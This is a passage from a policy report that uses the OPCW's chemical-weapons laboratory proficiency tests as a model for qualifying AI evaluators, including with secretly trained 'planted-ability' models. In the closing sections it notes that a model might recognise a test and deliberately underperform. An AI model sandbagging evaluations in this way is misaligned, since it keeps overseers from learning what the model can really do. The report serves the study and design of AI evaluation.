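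This is a strong objection to spending $30 million, but a weaker one to employing a few people who can check foreign results. A government can act on a result without stopping a release, for example by bringing forward security updates, warning hospitals or keeping a model out of a ministry. Some of the work also helps defenders directly, because engineers who build a cyber range based on the national grid will probably find weaknesses in the grid itself.

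Kenya would probably make the best use of its scarce specialists by forming a small team to check others' results, with one or two people seconded abroad. India and Brazil have enough universities and public money to justify adding something like the $3 million network. They should expand it only if it can recruit without taking people from the agencies that defend their hospitals, banks and power grids.

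## The chemical weapons laboratories: how an international network earns trust

If a university in Nairobi or Kanpur evaluated an AI model, it would have to convince governments that had never worked with it. Laboratories that test for chemical weapons have the same problem. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, oversees the treaty that bans these weapons. To find out whether a soil sample contains traces of a nerve agent, it uses a network of national laboratories, including some in the United States, Russia, China and Iran.

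### How a laboratory qualifies

Only a "designated" laboratory may analyse samples from a real inspection or investigation. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists the conditions for designation. A recognised accreditation body must have approved the laboratory's work on chemical warfare agents, normally under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. The laboratory must also have entered at least three of the last five proficiency tests and done well in its last three.

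In a proficiency test, every laboratory gets samples to which the organisers have secretly added certain chemicals. Many are substances that chemical weapons break down into, such as thiodiglycol, which forms when mustard gas reacts with water. Wired-GOV's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention* quotes a scientist at Dstl, Britain's defence laboratory, who says teams have 15 days from opening the samples to reporting their results.

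The results vary a lot from test to test. The OPCW (2026) gave 12 of 25 laboratories an A in the test that ended in March 2026, but only two of 17 in the previous test (OPCW, 2025).

| Grade | Meaning | 56th test, 2024–25 | 57th test, 2025 | 58th test, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Found every planted chemical, with enough evidence | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| B | Found all but one | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| C | Found more than it missed | 6 | 8 | 3 |
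| D | Found fewer than half | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| F | Reported a chemical that should not have been there | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| F* | Reported too late | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A laboratory needs three As, or two As and a B, in its last three tests to keep its status. Many of the laboratories with lower grades in the table had not yet qualified.

Laboratories must support their correct answers with evidence. In the 58th test, Hungary's military laboratory named all seven chemicals but got a D because its data did not prove any of them.

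The OPCW is particularly strict about false positives, which could lead it to accuse a government of a chemical attack that never happened. In 2025, Algeria's laboratory identified six of the seven planted chemicals but also reported one that the OPCW judged to be a false positive, and got an F. The laboratory appears in the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2024) but not in the March 2026 list. The OPCW doesn't say why, but the F is probably the reason.

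After a failure, the OPCW can suspend a laboratory or withdraw its designation. Either way the laboratory gets no more real samples, though it can still do other work for the organisation. Any laboratory that makes an error must explain the cause and its response before it can enter another test. Four laboratories were under suspension in March 2026. Judging by the published grades, they were those of Japan, Poland and Romania and one of India's two.

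### Who sets the tests

The OPCW's own laboratory organises the tests and is accredited for that work under a separate standard. One designated laboratory prepares the samples and another marks the results. The OPCW then discusses the draft marks with the participants, who have two weeks to comment.

Countries take turns preparing the tests and marking them. Britain prepared the samples for the 56th test and Brazil marked it. South Korea prepared the samples for the 58th and Spain marked it. For 2026, the OPCW (2025) scheduled Belgium to prepare one test and China to mark it, then Norway to prepare the next and the United States to mark it. Each country therefore has its work marked by others, sometimes including its rivals.

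Laboratories that help prepare or mark a test do not take it themselves, but they can earn an A for this work, which counts towards keeping their status. A university network could give its members similar credit for preparing or marking tests.

### How the OPCW handles real samples

Inspectors or the OPCW's laboratory split a sample and send the parts to at least two designated laboratories, which analyse them independently. A chain of custody, the record of everyone who has held the sample, makes it hard to swap or alter a part unnoticed. The OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* lists keeping this record among the skills that the proficiency tests cover.

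Controls help rule out contamination. According to slides by Havva Atas, who heads Türkiye's designated laboratory, each test sample comes with a control and a "matrix blank", which is the same material without the planted chemicals. If a chemical also turns up in the blank, it probably came from the material or the laboratory's equipment.

The OPCW publishes each laboratory's grades but keeps secret which laboratories analysed a particular real sample. This secrecy probably makes it harder for a government to pressure them.

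Using two laboratories protects well against one laboratory's mistake but less well against a mistake that many would make. The OPCW (2025) reports such a case in the 56th test. Fifteen participants were on its list of designated laboratories at the time. On average, they missed, or failed to prove, one in eight of the planted chemicals. If those misses had been independent and spread evenly, any two laboratories would both have missed a given chemical less than 2% of the time. But eight of the 15 missed the same chemical, so two picked at random would both have missed it about 27% of the time.

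For the same reason, an AI network should pair sites that use different software and prompts.

### Which countries take part

In March 2026 the OPCW had 29 designated laboratories for environmental samples, in 24 countries. Eighteen of those countries are high-income by the World Bank's July 2025 classification. The other six (Brazil, China, India, Iran, Pakistan and Türkiye) are middle-income and have eight of the laboratories. No low-income country has one, and no African country has had one since Algeria's disappeared from the list.

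A separate scheme covers biomedical samples, such as blood and urine. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples* (2024) lists 18 laboratories in 14 countries. In the 2025 round, 22 of 24 laboratories received an A (OPCW, 2025), so these tests may be easier for the laboratories that enter.

Middle-income countries are better represented here than in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, where Kenya is the only one among ten members. They also help run the tests as well as take them. In 2021 Brazil's army laboratory became the first in Latin America to qualify, and less than four years later it was marking other countries' work.

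Most designated laboratories belong to defence ministries or other state bodies, which already have guards, secure buildings and cleared staff. Finland's laboratory, VERIFIN, is part of the University of Helsinki, so a university can meet the standard. But VERIFIN is a permanent institute with its own specialists, and few university groups that evaluate AI have anything similar.

The OPCW helps laboratories that want to qualify. They can start with a simpler competency test, or enter a proficiency test as an ungraded trial. A twinning programme pairs laboratories to exchange staff for training. In 2026 the OPCW advertised two-week courses in Helsinki, Pretoria, Gurugram and Madrid.

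Nigeria's food and drug agency improved its grade in each of two successive tests. In the 56th test, it provided enough evidence for only one of the eight chemicals and got a D. It got a C in the 57th and a B in the 58th, where it provided enough evidence for six of the seven chemicals. The OPCW's published results do not show whether its help caused the improvement. Kenya's government laboratory entered the 58th test as a trial participant and provided enough evidence for three of the chemicals.

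### An AI version

Cavanaugh and Camilleri have proposed a counterpart to part of this system, in which the UK Accreditation Service would certify private AI evaluators. Certification could check a site's security, records and procedures, much as accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025 does for a chemistry laboratory. The rest of the design below is this report's inference from the OPCW's practice.

An AI proficiency test could use models with planted abilities. A coordinating office would choose a task that an open-weight model cannot do, then secretly train some copies until they can. The task could be harmless, such as exploiting a flaw in a computer system the office has made up. Each evaluator would get seven models, some trained and some not, and would have to find out which could do the task. The untrained copies would work like the chemists' blanks. An evaluator who guessed would have a 1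 in 128 (2<sup>7</sup>) chance of being right about all seven.

The office could also vary how hard the ability is to find. One model might show it when first asked, another only with the right tools and a large token budget, and a third only after further training. The test would directly measure how well evaluators elicit abilities, which inspecting paperwork can't do. If an evaluator missed every ability that needed a large budget, nobody should rely on its finding that a new model lacks such abilities.

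Computing would be a small part of the cost. If the models fitted on one server with eight GPUs, renting it would cost about $4,000 a week at $3 per GPU-hour. The office would spend more on the people who invent new tasks and check that the training has worked.

For a real evaluation, the office would give the same test to two qualified sites without telling either who the other was. Comparing their results could catch faults like the one behind the 2024 gap between three national institutes' scores. At the end of each run, before seeing the other's results, each site would send the office a digital fingerprint of its logs. If anyone changed a log later, the fingerprint would no longer match. The logs would also have to record everyone who had access, as a chain of custody does.

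A site that did badly on the planted models would lose access to models without safeguards until it passed again. It could still write tasks and read transcripts, just as a suspended chemistry laboratory can do other work. This penalty would matter only if developers agreed to give qualified sites models without safeguards.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The office would know what it had planted in a model, but not everything else the model could do. The OPCW automatically fails a laboratory that reports a false positive. The office couldn't do the same to an evaluator that reported an unexpected ability, because the ability might be real. It would have to ask for the evaluator's logs and try to repeat the result.

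A planted ability might also be easier to find than one a model picked up during ordinary training. Unlike a chemical, a model might recognise a test and do badly on purpose. A site that failed the planted test would clearly need to improve, but a pass would be weaker evidence that it could find every danger in a new model.

Chemists, like AI evaluators, can't always prove that something is absent. A clean soil sample doesn't show that nobody used a weapon, because inspectors may have dug in the wrong place or arrived too late. But chemists know how the main agents break down and how small an amount their instruments can detect. AI evaluators have no comparable detection limit. Planted models could provide a rough one, for example by showing that a site usually finds abilities that take up to 50 million tokens to appear.

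Investigators can also return to a chemical case years later if someone has stored the samples properly. In January 2026 the OPCW published its investigators' report on events in Kafr Zeita, Syria, in October 2016. An evaluator who wanted to recheck a closed model after nine years would probably find that the developer had withdrawn it.

The OPCW also relies on a treaty that requires member countries to declare certain chemical activities and admit inspectors. AI developers, however, mostly choose whether to share their models, although the European Commission has some power to demand access. Universities could write common standards into a contract, but they could not make a developer or a foreign government accept those standards.

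The treaty does not keep politics out of the OPCW. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that the head of China's delegation had complained of "a growing tendency toward politicization and division" there. Yet Chinese, Russian, British and American laboratories all took the 58th test that winter, and all got As. Governments that distrust one another can still cooperate on technical tests, at least when the organisers know the right answers.

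The network also depends on a centre. The OPCW's laboratory coordinates the tests, and its Director-General decides who qualifies. A federation of universities that shared these jobs equally would have to judge its own members, and might hesitate to suspend one. It would do better to give the work to an outside body, perhaps a national measurement laboratory such as France's LNE. That body would need skilled staff and a secure place to keep the test answers, but not a large computing cluster.

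The OPCW's pace would be too slow for AI. It runs two environmental tests a year, and the 58th took about five months. A new laboratory needs three good results, so even one that never fails will wait more than a year to qualify. New kinds of test take much longer to develop. The OPCW has been working on one for toxins such as ricin since 2016 and describes its latest trial as only a second step towards an official version (OPCW, 2026). AI models can outgrow a test within months, as GPT-6 Astra did with ExploitBench. AI evaluators would need smaller and more frequent tests, with new planted models for each generation, because a site that could get the best out of last year's models may not be able to do so with this year's.
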